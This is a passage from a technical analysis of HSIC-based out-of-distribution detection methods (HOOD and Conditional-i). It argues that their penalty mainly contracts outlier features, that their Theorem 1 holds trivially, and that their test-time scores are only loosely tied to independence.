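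Reordering the outliers reorders the rows and columns of the centred matrix $\tilde L = HLH$ together. Diagonal entries stay on the diagonal, and the others stay off it. After averaging over all orders, every diagonal entry is therefore the same and equals $\mathrm{tr}(\tilde L)/N$. The off-diagonal entries are also all the same, and since each row still sums to zero, they equal $-\mathrm{tr}(\tilde L)/(N(N-1))$. A matrix with these entries is a multiple of the centring matrix:

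$$\operatorname{avg}\,\tilde L = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde L)}{N-1}\,H$$

The estimate is $\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L)/(N-1)^2$. Multiplying $\tilde K$ by $H$ changes nothing, because $\tilde K$ is already centred, so the average is

$$\operatorname{avg}\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(HKH)\;\mathrm{tr}(HLH)}{(N-1)^3}$$

The result no longer depends on how inliers and outliers are paired. One trace depends only on the inliers and the other only on the outliers, and each measures how spread out its group is. With a linear kernel, $\mathrm{tr}(HKH)$ is the sum of squared distances of the inlier features from their mean.

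In the four-point example, where both groups contain two zeros and two ones, each trace is 1 and $N - 1 = 3$, so the average is 1/27. Counting gives the same average. The outliers have six possible orders. Two of them, (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0), give an estimate of 1/9, and the other four give 0.

Gretton and colleagues prove the corresponding result for random samples. When two variables are independent, the expected value of the biased HSIC estimate is the product of their total variances in the kernel's feature space, divided by the sample size. They use this to set the threshold above which an estimate counts as evidence of dependence. Another way to set the threshold is to keep one variable fixed, shuffle the other many times and recompute HSIC each time, which shows how the estimate is distributed when the variables are independent. HOOD pairs inliers with outliers at random, so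 its pairs are in effect already shuffled.

For a Gaussian kernel, every feature has a similarity of 1 to itself, and the formula simplifies to

$$\operatorname{avg}\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{(1 - \bar k)(1 - \bar l)}{N - 1}$$

where $\bar k$ is the mean similarity between different inliers in the batch and $\bar l$ is the mean similarity between different outliers. Suppose $N = 128$ and $\bar k = 0.2$. If $\bar l$ is 0.5, the average penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 / 127, or about 0.00315. If training raises $\bar l$ to 0.9, the average penalty falls to about 0.00063. The penalty has shrunk to a fifth of its size, while the true dependence was zero the whole time.

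A single batch has only one pairing (two in HOOD), so its estimate will differ from the average. The difference is large in the four-point example, where the estimate is either zero or three times the average, but it should be much smaller for real features. Gretton and colleagues' variance formula for independent variables implies that, in large samples, the standard deviation of the estimate is about $\sqrt{2/(D_z D_g)}$ times its mean, where $D_z$ and $D_g$ are the effective numbers of directions in which the inliers and outliers vary. With 50 directions for inliers and 20 for outliers, the standard deviation is about 4.5% of the mean, so nearly every batch would give a value close to the product of the spreads.

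### Why the outliers draw together

The gradient shows the same effect on individual outliers. Writing out the linear-kernel gradient for outlier $i$ in terms of the centred features $\tilde z$ and $\tilde g$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}}{\partial g_i} = \frac{2}{(N-1)^2}\Big[\|\tilde z_i\|^2\,\tilde g_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (\tilde z_i^\top \tilde z_j)\,\tilde g_j\Big]$$

The first term points from the outliers' mean toward outlier $i$, so gradient descent on it pulls the outlier toward the mean, whichever inlier it is paired with. The terms in the sum depend on how the inliers and outliers are paired. They can push outlier $i$ in any direction in a given batch, but over all pairings they mostly cancel, leaving a small extra pull toward the mean.

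The contraction of the outliers as a group doesn't depend on averaging. With a linear kernel, halving every outlier's distance from the mean cuts the estimate to a quarter of its value under any pairing. A small gradient step on the outlier features therefore always reduces their total variance, unless the estimate is already zero.

The formula treats the two groups symmetrically, so the penalty also falls if the inliers become more similar to each other. Cross-entropy breaks the symmetry because it keeps $\bar k$ low and has no such effect on $\bar l$. The penalty's pull on the inliers also weakens during training. In the Gaussian formula, the pull toward a higher $\bar l$ is proportional to $1 - \bar k$, and the pull toward a higher $\bar k$ is proportional to $1 - \bar l$. With the numbers above, these factors start at 0.8 and 0.5. Once the outliers reach a mean similarity of 0.9, the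 first is still 0.8 and the second has fallen to 0.1.

By contrast, under a penalty that maximises the MMD between the two groups, the pressure on inliers to resemble each other never weakens. This could be one reason HOOD did better than the MMD baseline on CIFAR-100 and Places365, although neither method had to remove any dependence.

With a Gaussian kernel, 128 pairs and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty averages at most 1/127, or about 0.008, whereas a classifier that guesses among 100 classes has a cross-entropy of 4.6. But no other term in the loss acts on the outliers, so even a penalty this small can move their features a long way over 100 epochs, at least where this doesn't interfere with classifying the inliers.

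The penalty does not determine where the outliers gather. Since shifting the whole group leaves HSIC unchanged, the penalty would be just as low if all the outliers landed in the middle of the inlier class "bus". With a linear kernel, the average penalty depends only on each group's total variance. For a given total variance, it is therefore the same whether the outliers vary along the same directions as the inliers or along different ones. This is hard to reconcile with the statement by Lin and colleagues that the loss confines outliers to a subspace of features independent of the inliers'.

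The contraction could still help detection because both groups share one feature extractor. The extractor has to give thousands of unlike images nearly the same feature while keeping 100 inlier classes apart, so it has to respond to whatever distinguishes those classes and ignore most other variation. An unfamiliar image would then probably produce a feature close to that of the training outliers. This is a guess about how such networks generalise, and the derivation doesn't prove it. If it is right, HOOD is closer to outlier exposure than its motivation suggests. Outlier exposure trains every outlier toward one specified output, while HOOD trains them toward a common feature that isn't specified in advance.

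### What the falling HSIC curve can show

Lin and colleagues plotted a low HSIC curve for HOOD's training and read it as a sign that inliers carry less information about outliers. Their account predicts a low curve, and HOOD detected outliers better than most of its competitors in their experiments. The derivation is compatible with both results and undermines only the explanation.

Contraction of the outlier features would produce the same curve, so the plot can't distinguish a fall in dependence from a fall in spread. When batches are paired at random, the HSIC estimate is on average the product of the inlier and outlier spreads, so it will fall in any network whose outlier features draw together. Training without the penalty does less to draw them together, so the curve should stay higher.

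Dividing each estimate by its average over all pairings of the same batch would distinguish the two cases. If the pairs are unrelated, the ratio should stay close to 1 throughout training, however far the raw estimate falls. If training removed real dependence, the ratio would start well above 1 and fall. In the four-point example, the ratio is 3 for the matching order.

Wang and colleagues come close to the contraction account when describing their own method. They write that, as more inlier classes enter the penalty, the network learns to shrink the subspace in which the training outliers can lie. They attribute this to conditional independence, but Conditional-i also pairs stored inlier features with whichever outliers are in the current batch. Contraction would also explain why HOOD did equally well with linear and Gaussian kernels, since both penalise spread.

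Because the true HSIC is zero, the average estimate is entirely bias. Wang and colleagues treat this bias as an error that does harm in small batches, but under the contraction account it provides all of the useful training signal.

In their batch-size experiment, AUPR dropped sharply once the inlier batch was smaller than 64, but this doesn't settle the disagreement because the penalty may have been too heavy for small batches. The average penalty is proportional to $1/(N-1)$, so at the same $\lambda$ and the same spreads it is 17 times as large with 16 inliers as with 256. In a separate experiment, they found that raising $\lambda$ past 0.03 made detection worse, partly because the penalty began to damage the classifier. Repeating the batch-size experiment with $\lambda$ scaled in proportion to $N - 1$ could test this explanation.

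### Experiments that would decide

The most direct test is to train HOOD with an unbiased estimator. Gretton and colleagues give one that leaves out comparisons of an example with itself, and Zhang and colleagues describe a form of it that requires computation proportional to the square of the batch size, as the biased estimator does. In the four-point example, the unbiased estimator gives 1/6 for the two orders with total dependence and −1/12 for the other four, so its average is zero. The average over orders is also zero for any batch and any network, so the average gradient is zero too.

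If contraction is responsible for HOOD's gains, the unbiased version should detect outliers no better than a network trained with $\lambda = 0$. If bias is merely a nuisance, as Wang and colleagues suppose, removing it should improve detection, most of all in small batches. The outliers should still pass through the $\lambda = 0$ network, in case their effect on batch normalisation matters.

A second experiment would drop the pairing and penalise spread directly, using $\mathrm{tr}(HKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(HLH)/(N-1)^3$ in place of HSIC. A simpler version would penalise only the outliers' spread. If either matched HOOD to within the variation between training runs, there would be little reason to describe the method in terms of independence. If both fell short, the part of the gradient that depends on the pairing must help, perhaps by adding noise that keeps the network from overfitting.

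Re-pairing the inliers and outliers in the same batch would also test the contraction account. Shuffling the outliers once can't make a systematic difference, because their order was already arbitrary. Averaging the estimate over, say, 50 random orders would remove most of the pairing's influence and leave the spread term intact. If the contraction account is right, detection should then stay the same or improve slightly.

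All three changes affect only the few lines of code that compute the HSIC term, and Lin and colleagues have released their training code.

These experiments would test the explanation of HOOD's results, but not the original idea that independence from inliers helps a network recognise outliers. Testing that idea requires related pairs, which could be made by matching each inlier with the training outlier that most resembles it, so that a photograph of a pickup truck is always paired with some other vehicle. The true HSIC would then usually be above zero, and a network could lower it by making the outlier's feature less informative about its partner. Comparing this version with one that uses the same images in random order, and penalises the same amount of spread, would show whether removing dependence helps the network recognise outliers.

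## Penalising dependence class by class, and the theorem about generative processes

Conditional-i keeps HOOD's classification loss and its random pairing of inliers with outliers, but applies HSIC to one inlier class at a time. Wang and colleagues justify this change by arguing that independence within every class is a stricter requirement than independence from the inliers as a whole. They add that splitting the inliers by class lets them model how the data arise, and they prove a theorem about that model.

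### One generating process per class

In this model, each inlier class $c$ has a generating function $G^{(c)}$ that turns a hidden vector $w^{(c)}$, called a latent variable, into an image. All outliers share another function $G^{(o)}$ with its own latent variable $\beta$:

$$x_i^{(c)} = G^{(c)}\big(w_i^{(c)}\big), \qquad a_i = G^{(o)}(\beta_i)$$

Each image has its own value of the latent variable. For a photograph of a bus, that value must determine everything in the picture, including the street and the weather, because $G^{(c)}$ has no other input. The idea comes from independent component analysis, a family of methods for recovering hidden independent sources from observed mixtures. Unlike those methods, Conditional-i never estimates the latent variables or the generating functions during training. They matter only for the theorem.

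The notation is also confusing because Wang and colleagues use $w^{(c)}$ for both the latent variable and the final-layer weight vector of class $c$. The weight vector is the same for every image of a class, so if it were the latent variable, $G^{(c)}$ would produce the same image every time.

The penalty averages one HSIC estimate per class:

$$R = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\mathrm{tr}\big(K^{(c)} H L H\big)}{(N-1)^2}$$

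$K^{(c)}$ holds the similarities among $N$ inliers of class $c$, $L$ holds those among $N$ outliers, and $H$ is the centring matrix from before. The full loss is the cross-entropy plus $\lambda R$.

### Memory banks and one training step

Each class needs $N$ inliers of its own. With $N = 256$, covering all the classes of CIFAR-100 would take 25,600 images per step, about half the training set. ImageNet-1K has photographs in 1,000 classes, so covering them all with $N = 512$ would take 512,000 images per step.

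Conditional-i avoids this by reusing features from earlier steps. It keeps one memory bank per class, a first-in-first-out queue of $N$ features. A step on CIFAR-100 goes as follows.

1. Draw 256 labelled inliers and $N$ unlabelled outliers, and run them all through the feature extractor.
2. Compute the cross-entropy on the inliers.
3. Add each inlier's feature to the bank of its class, and drop the oldest feature in that bank.
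4. Choose $\hat C$ classes at random, and build $K^{(c)}$ from the bank of each chosen class.
5. Build $L$ from the current outliers, compute HSIC for each chosen class, and average the results.
6. Multiply the average by $\lambda$, add it to the cross-entropy, and update the network.

Every class uses the same outlier matrix $L$, so the average in step 5 equals a single HSIC estimate computed from the average of the chosen $K^{(c)}$. The multiplication by $L$ therefore takes the same amount of computation for 1,000 classes as for one.

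The banks contain features of different ages. If a bank is as large as the inlier batch, as the notation suggests, a batch of 256 adds about 2.6 features to each of the 100 banks, and replacing a bank's contents takes about 100 steps. In general, replacement takes about as many steps as there are classes, so the oldest features in an ImageNet-1K bank were computed about 1,000 steps earlier.

This also changes which features the penalty can move. Gradient descent can't alter a stored feature, which is a fixed list of numbers, and the current batch supplies only about 1% of a CIFAR-100 bank and about 0.1% of an ImageNet-1K bank. Conditional-i's penalty therefore acts almost entirely on the outliers, whereas HOOD's acts on both inliers and outliers.

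### Independence within classes and from the mixture

HOOD measures dependence on a mixture of all the inlier classes. Suppose instead that within every class the inlier feature $z$ is independent of the outlier feature $g$, and that $g$ has the same distribution whichever class it is paired with. Then

$$p(z, g) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(z \mid c)\,p(g) = p(z)\,p(g)$$

so the outlier features are also independent of the mixture. The reverse doesn't hold, as the first row of the table shows. Each pair gives an inlier's feature and then its partner's, and HSIC uses a linear kernel.

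| Pairs in class A | Pairs in class B | HSIC within each class | HSIC over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1/4 | 0 |
| (0, 0), (0, 0) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 0 | 1/9 |

In the first row, the features match in class A and are opposite in class B, so the dependence disappears when the classes are pooled. HOOD's penalty would be zero, but Conditional-i's would be nonzero.

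The second row shows why the condition on $g$ matters. Both class penalties are zero because nothing varies within either class, yet the outlier's feature reveals its partner's class. Conditional-i rules this out by using the same outliers for every class.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one-dimensional features. The vector $z^{(c)}$ contains the standardised features of $N$ inliers from class $c$, and the vector $g$ contains those of their $N$ partners. With a linear kernel, HSIC is proportional to the squared dot product of the two vectors. Conditional-i's penalty is zero only if $g$ is orthogonal to every $z^{(c)}$. HOOD's penalty is zero whenever $g$ is orthogonal to the weighted sum $\sum_c p(c)\,z^{(c)}$, so a positive covariance with one class can cancel a negative covariance with another.

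For example, take two equally common classes with $z^{(1)} = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $z^{(2)} = (1, -1, 1, -1)$, and let $g = z^{(1)} - z^{(2)} = (0, 2, -2, 0)$. The weighted sum is $(1, 0, 0, -1)$, and its dot product with $g$ is 0. The dot products of $g$ with $z^{(1)}$ and $z^{(2)}$ are 4 and −4. HOOD's penalty is zero even though $g$ consists entirely of inlier features.

The logic is correct, but every network satisfies both conditions when the pairs are random, so any advantage of Conditional-i over HOOD must have some other cause.

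A second argument is that HOOD's mixture gives more weight to common classes, while Conditional-i weights all classes equally. This difference could matter when the inlier data has a few large classes and many small ones, but it can't matter much for CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images in every class.

### How many classes to include

On ImageNet-1K, Wang and colleagues varied $\hat C$, the number of classes in the penalty at each step, while still training the classifier on all 1,000. Outliers are the positive class here and in the tables that follow, so FPR95 measures how often inliers are wrongly flagged as outliers.

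| Classes per step | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.08% | 84.98% | 47.42% |
| 5 | 47.18% | 85.14% | 47.73% |
| 10 | 46.83% | 85.63% | 49.87% |
| 100 | 45.43% | 85.60% | 49.24% |
| 1,000 | 42.84% | 86.79% | 55.00% |

They describe performance as improving steadily on all metrics, which is roughly right, though AUROC and AUPR dip slightly between 10 and 100 classes. Most of the gain comes between 100 and 1,000 classes.

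Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking subspace described earlier, but random pairing could be another explanation. With a linear kernel, the part of an outlier's gradient that depends on the pairing is about $\sqrt{N/(D\hat C)}$ times as large as the steady pull toward the outliers' mean, where $D$ is the effective number of directions in which the features of one class vary. If $N = 512$ and $D = 20$, the ratio is about 5 with one class, 0.5 with 100 classes and 0.16 with 1,000. Adding classes would thus change the gradient from mostly random to mostly pulling the outliers toward their mean. The value of $D$ is a guess, but for any plausible value the ratio still decreases as the number of classes grows from 100 to 1,000.

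Wang and colleagues' released demo code for ImageNet-1K trains with `--sample-cls 1`. If this sets the number of classes per step, the demo uses the setting with the lowest AUROC and AUPR in the table. The option could instead be a switch that turns class sampling on, like the neighbouring `--shuffle-ood 1`, so anyone reproducing the 42.84% would need to check which it is.

### Batch size and penalty weight

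The full CIFAR-100 results of the batch-size experiment show that the sharp drop in AUPR at 16 inliers, mentioned earlier, is local.

| Inlier batch | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33.37% | 87.43% | 47.30% |
| 32 | 34.02% | 89.79% | 57.28% |
| 64 | 33.94% | 89.91% | 61.09% |
| 128 | 33.02% | 89.95% | 61.30% |
| 256 | 32.66% | 90.03% | 61.48% |

Increasing the batch size from 64 to 256 cuts the bias of the HSIC estimate to about a quarter of its value but raises AUPR by only 0.4 points. If the bias is harmful, as Wang and colleagues suppose, its effect is negligible at practical batch sizes.

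They also varied the penalty weight from 0.006 to 0.1 and found the best results at 0.03. The plotted values match the CIFAR-100 experiments. At this weight, with a Gaussian kernel and 256 unrelated pairs, the penalty $\lambda R$ averages at most 0.03/255, or only about 0.0001. The corresponding limit for HOOD, with the CIFAR-100 settings of Lin and colleagues, is about 67 times as high.

Even at a penalty weight of 0.006, FPR95 stayed below about 37%, compared with 65.84% for an ordinary classifier that uses the maximum softmax probability. A very weak penalty may be enough to gather the outliers, but the two methods use different test scores, which may explain some of the improvement.

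Wang and colleagues state that Conditional-i with $\lambda = 0$ reduces to the ordinary classifier. The two have the same loss, but the ordinary classifier never processes outliers. Applying Conditional-i's own score to a $\lambda = 0$ network that does process them would show how much the penalty contributes.

### Banks without classes

Conditional-i differs from HOOD by storing inliers in banks and sorting them by class. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues built a control called HOOD-bank, which has the same banks but puts each new inlier feature in a randomly chosen one. The intervals are the reported variation between runs.

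| Inliers | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | HOOD | 33.20 ± 0.6% | 89.81 ± 0.2% | 59.18 ± 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | HOOD-bank | 32.97 ± 0.3% | 89.87 ± 0.2% | 60.16 ± 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Conditional-i | 32.66 ± 0.2% | 90.03 ± 0.1% | 61.48 ± 0.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | HOOD | 46.30 ± 0.7% | 84.28 ± 0.2% | 50.50 ± 1.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | HOOD-bank | 48.42 ± 0.6% | 84.67 ± 0.4% | 47.31 ± 0.8% |
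| ImageNet-1K | Conditional-i | 42.84 ± 0.9% | 86.79 ± 0.2% | 55.00 ± 0.6% |

On CIFAR-100 the three methods perform similarly, and the banks account for nearly half of Conditional-i's small gain in AUPR over HOOD. On ImageNet-1K the banks alone make FPR95 and AUPR worse, but sorting by class more than makes up for it. This is the best evidence for the class-by-class penalty.

It is also hard to explain on the contraction account. If the penalty only draws the outliers together, it shouldn't matter which inliers are in the banks, except that a mixed bank is more spread out than a bank of one class, which makes the penalty stronger at the same $\lambda$. HOOD-bank may therefore have run with too heavy a penalty, but the main text gives neither its weight nor its test score. A fair comparison would choose $\lambda$ separately for each method so that the average pull on the outliers is equal,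 and use the same test score for both. If Conditional-i were still more than five points ahead on FPR95, contraction couldn't be the whole explanation.

Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the conditional latent model, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that sorting the banks by class helps. HOOD also has a lower FPR95 than Conditional-i when Conditional-i includes only one class per step (46.30% against 47.08%), so the class labels help only in combination with many classes.

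### Theorem 1

The theorem concerns an idealised version of training in which Wang and colleagues replace the penalty with strict constraints. They minimise the cross-entropy over all networks for which the features of every inlier class are independent of the outlier features and every feature has length 1. The loss used in practice has no term for feature length.

They collect one inlier from each class and one outlier into a single input, and write $F^{(c)}(x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(C)}, a)$ for the feature of the inlier from class $c$. Their assumptions are, in words:

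- The generating functions and the feature extractor are three times differentiable, and the third derivatives of the features with respect to the latent variables lie between $-M$ and $M$.
- The latent variable $w^{(c)}$ can be recovered exactly from the feature of the inlier.
- The squared distance between that feature and $w^{(c)}$ is never more than $\nu$.
- The components of the features and of $w^{(c)}$ are no larger than $B$ in absolute value.
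- The Rademacher complexity of the networks, which measures how well they can fit random noise on $N$ samples, is at most $\mathfrak{R}_N$.

For any solution of the constrained problem, the theorem then bounds how strongly component $i$ of an inlier's feature responds to component $j$ of the outlier's latent variable. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial F_i^{(c)}(x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(C)}, a)}{\partial \beta_j}\right| \le K M^{1/3} \epsilon^{1/3}, \qquad \epsilon = \nu + K_1 \mathfrak{R}_N + 4B^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

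where $K$ and $K_1$ are positive constants. The bound shrinks slowly with more data. If $\mathfrak{R}_N$ falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, halving the part that depends on $N$ takes 64 times as many samples, and the part that comes from $\nu$ doesn't shrink at all.

Wang and colleagues interpret the result as disentanglement, meaning that changes in the process that generates outliers do not change the features of inliers. They say this explains why independence helps detection, and they hope it also holds for new outliers whose generating process truly differs from that of the inliers.

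Some of the theorem's assumptions are hard to reconcile with the experiments. The image networks, ResNet18 and WideResNet, use activation functions with a kink at zero, so they aren't differentiable everywhere, let alone three times. Exact recovery of $w^{(c)}$ would require a 512-number feature to preserve everything about a photograph, even though discarding irrelevant details, such as the weather, can help a classifier. The theorem also has a more basic problem that would remain even if all the assumptions held.

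### A derivative that is always zero

The network computes an inlier's feature from that inlier alone, and the model generates the inlier from $w^{(c)}$ alone. Substituting one into the other gives

$$F^{(c)}(x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(C)}, a) = f\big(G^{(c)}(w^{(c)})\big) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial F^{(c)}}{\partial \beta} = 0$$

The outlier's latent variable doesn't appear in the formula, so the derivative is zero for a network trained with Conditional-i, for one trained without outliers, and for one with random weights. The theorem's inequality holds with or without independence, because zero is smaller than any positive number.

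A classifier handles one image at a time, apart from the slight mixing that batch normalisation causes during training. Listing all the images as inputs to $F^{(c)}$ makes a dependence on $\beta$ look possible, as it would be in a network that received the whole collection at once and mixed its contents.

For a network that did mix its inputs, the bound would still follow without independence. By the third assumption, each component of the feature stays within $\sqrt{\nu}$ of the same component of $w^{(c)}$, whatever the value of $\beta$. If only $\beta_j$ changes, by a step $\Delta$ in each direction, the two resulting values of the component differ by at most $2\sqrt{\nu}$. Dividing by $2\Delta$ approximates the derivative, and the limit on the third derivative controls the error of the approximation:

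$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i^{(c)}}{\partial \beta_j}\right| \le \frac{\sqrt{\nu}}{\Delta} + \frac{M\Delta^2}{6}$$

The right side is smallest at $\Delta^3 = 3\sqrt{\nu}/M$, where it equals $\tfrac{3}{2}(M/3)^{1/3}\nu^{1/3}$, or about $1.04\,M^{1/3}\nu^{1/3}$. Since $\nu$ is one of the terms in $\epsilon$, this bound has the same form as the theorem's and is at least as tight, up to the constant. It requires only that $\beta_j$ can move by $\Delta$ in either direction. So the assumption about $\nu$, as written, already implies the conclusion, because a feature that always stays close to $w^{(c)}$ can't respond much to anything else.

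Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only perfect independence, and they leave the case of a nonzero penalty to future work. But with random pairing, the constraint excludes nothing, so an ordinary classifier satisfies it too.

### The multiview theorem behind the proof

The proof adapts a technique from Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, where a very similar bound does say something about the network. Their data come in matched pairs, called views, such as a rotated image of a handwritten digit and a noisy image of the same kind of digit. Each view combines a shared latent variable $s$ with a private one, $c^{(1)}$ or $c^{(2)}$:

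$$x^{(1)} = G^{(1)}(s, c^{(1)}), \qquad x^{(2)} = G^{(2)}(s, c^{(2)})$$

Two networks compute features from the two views, and training makes part of one feature match the corresponding part of the other. The question is whether the matching part captures only what the views share. The derivative with respect to $c^{(1)}$ could easily be nonzero, because the first network receives an image that depends on $c^{(1)}$.

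To see why it becomes zero, hold $s$ and $c^{(2)}$ fixed and vary $c^{(1)}$. The second view doesn't change, so neither does its feature. If the two features always match, the first one can't change either. With finite data the match is imperfect, and Lyu and colleagues convert the matching error into a bound on the derivative by the same finite-difference step as above. The sum of squared derivatives is of order

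$$\left(D\,\mathfrak{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \nu^2\right)^{2/3}$$

where $D$ is the number of shared components. In this bound $\nu$ only requires that some function available to the network come close to recovering the shared part. In Theorem 1 it became a requirement on the trained features themselves.

Conditional-i has no substitute for the matched pairs. An inlier and its partner share no latent variable, and no term in the loss makes their features agree. The independence constraint can't replace the pairs, since Lyu and colleagues prove that the shared part can be recovered with or without it.

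Lyu and colleagues do use independence, but for a different purpose: to separate the shared part of a feature from the private part. On images of model cars, leaving out the independence term could let information about the type of car leak into the part meant for the viewing angle. Both parts come from the same image, so there can be real dependence between them for a penalty to remove. Lyu and colleagues mention HSIC as an option but prefer a pair of small networks that search for remaining correlation, because kernels can take a lot of memory and are sensitive to their bandwidth.

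### What a guarantee for detection would need

Even a meaningful bound on Theorem 1's derivative would not show that outliers can be detected, because it concerns the wrong features. A detector fails when an outlier's feature looks like an inlier's. The penalty allows all the outliers' features to land in the middle of the class "bus". In that case the theorem's conclusion would still hold, but the detector would accept every outlier as a bus.

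A bound on detection error also has to account for the difference between training and test data. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives such a bound for a method that trains a detector with the help of a more general reference model. The bound covers errors in both classifying inliers and detecting outliers, where the correct output for an outlier gives every class equal probability. It includes terms for how far the trained model is from the correct outputs, how far it is from the reference model, and how much the test data differ from the training data. Theorem 1 has no counterpart to the third term, so it gives the same value whether the test outliers are more web photographs or X-rays.

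Other work studies when out-of-distribution detection can be learned at all. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that no algorithm can learn it in several general settings, and find conditions that make it learnable in some practical ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examine which conditions are sufficient when the algorithm sees only inliers during training. They call detection uniformly learnable if a single sample size is enough for every problem of a given type, and non-uniformly learnable if the sample size may depend on the problem.

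| What is known about inliers and outliers | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| They occupy regions that don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates the regions | Yes | If the inlier region has limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of either group changes smoothly | Yes | If the inlier region has limited size |
| No overlap, and the inlier region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
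| As in the row above, and the inliers have a density | Yes | No |

The first row matters most for class-based detection. At best, different classes occupy regions that don't overlap. That isn't enough, because any finite sample of inliers leaves infinitely many places where the outliers could be, some extremely close to the sample. A detector that is safe against all these possibilities has to reject a large share of the inliers.

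With a known gap $\tau$, the problem becomes manageable because the detector can accept any input within $\tau$ of a training inlier and reject the rest without letting in an outlier. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such gaps may exist in the feature space of a well-trained network. Conditional-i could help by creating one, but independence alone doesn't, as the outliers in the middle of "bus" show. A useful theorem about the method would bound the distance between inlier features and the features of outliers from new classes. The impossibility results don't rule out such a theorem, since Conditional-i has training outliers and the algorithms in the table have none. The theorem would still need an assumption about how the new outliers resemble the training outliers.

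The assumption that inlier and outlier regions don't overlap may be too strong. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove that, for any real dataset, outliers can overlap heavily with inliers in everything except their label. Their example is a detector for unfamiliar facial expressions, where inliers and outliers are both ordinary pictures of faces. A network trained without labels made little use of the eyebrows and mouth, so it could not distinguish the expressions. They prove that detection must fail whenever the training objective is independent of the labels.

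Conditional-i falls outside this result because it trains on inlier labels, as any ordinary classifier does. The cross-entropy term makes the features depend on the classes. The HSIC term uses the labels only to sort inliers into banks, and it has no labels for the outliers. If a new expression differs from the known ones in a detail that never helped to tell the known ones apart, neither term trains the network to detect that detail.

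## Scoring an input at test time

HOOD and Conditional-i train with HSIC but can't use it at test time, because a detector must score each input individually. Both methods therefore switch to a different score after training. The choice of score strongly affects their results, though the scores are only weakly connected to independence.

### Why HSIC can't score one input

HSIC needs $N$ pairs. With a single test feature $q$, the only way to fill the $N$ outlier places is to repeat it. Every entry of the outlier kernel matrix is then $k(q, q)$, and centring a matrix of equal entries leaves nothing:

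$$L = k(q,q)\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad HLH = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = 0$$

This holds for any kernel and any input. With a Gaussian kernel, $k(q,q) = 1$, so $L$ is the same for every input even before centring. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for not reusing the training penalty. The zero also makes sense statistically, because dependence concerns how two variables vary together and a single repeated feature doesn't vary.

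Collecting a batch of test inputs wouldn't help much, because HSIC would give one value for the whole batch. With arbitrary pairing, that value would mostly reflect the batch's spread, as it does in training.

### HOOD's inner-product score

Lin and colleagues replace HSIC with the largest absolute inner product between the test feature and a class mean:

$$Q(q) = \max_c \left|\mu_c^\top q\right|$$

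Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature of the training inliers in class $c$. They call the resulting value the correlation score, and a low score marks an outlier. Their released code evaluates the correlation and softmax scores with separate scripts.

Suppose two classes have mean features (4, 1) and (1, 3). A test feature of (3, 1) has inner products of 13 and 6 with them, so its score is 13. A test feature of (1, 1) has inner products of 5 and 4, so its score is 5. With a threshold of 8, the detector accepts the first input and flags the second. But a feature of (3, 3), which points in the same ambiguous direction as (1, 1), scores 15, which is higher than the score of (3, 1), a clear member of the first class.

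The reason is that an inner product is a product of lengths and a cosine:

$$\left|\mu_c^\top q\right| = \|\mu_c\|\,\|q\|\,\left|\cos(\mu_c, q)\right|$$

Doubling a feature doubles its score. The absolute value probably has no effect, because in the standard versions of the image networks that Lin and colleagues use, features are averages of non-negative activations, so the inner products can't be negative either.

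If the final layer's weight vectors equaled the class means, $Q$ would be the largest logit. Softmax would then give the features (3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 1) top probabilities of 99.9%, 95% and 73%, whereas $Q$ is highest for (3, 3). So the inner product, like the energy score, depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

Zhang et al. (2023) reach the same idea without mentioning independence. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on In-Distribution Data Patterns Memorization with Modern Hopfield Energy*, they start from a model of associative memory and store the average feature of each class as a remembered pattern. According to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.she*, the score is the inner product of the test feature with the mean feature of the predicted class. This differs only slightly from HOOD's score. The class means use only correctly classified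 training inputs, and the classifier picks the class, whereas HOOD takes the maximum over inner products.

### The claimed link to HSIC

Lin and colleagues present $Q$ as a stand-in for HSIC. They start from the linear-kernel form of HSIC, which is the squared size of the cross-covariance matrix, and fill the outlier matrix $G$ with copies of the test feature. They argue that a strong inner product between the test feature and any class implies a nonzero HSIC, and so that the feature depends on the inliers.

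The argument only gets started if we skip the centring, since centring the copies gives zero. Without it, take $N$ inliers from one class, with mean $\mu$, as the rows of $Z$. Then

$$Z^\top G = \sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j q^\top = N\mu q^\top, \qquad \left\|Z^\top G\right\|_F = N\,\|\mu\|\,\|q\|$$

The matrix norm depends on $q$ only through its length. For the class with mean (4, 1), test features of (3, 1) and (1, 3) give the same norm, although their inner products with the mean are 13 and 7. Any effect of a feature's direction on $Q$ must therefore come from something other than this norm.

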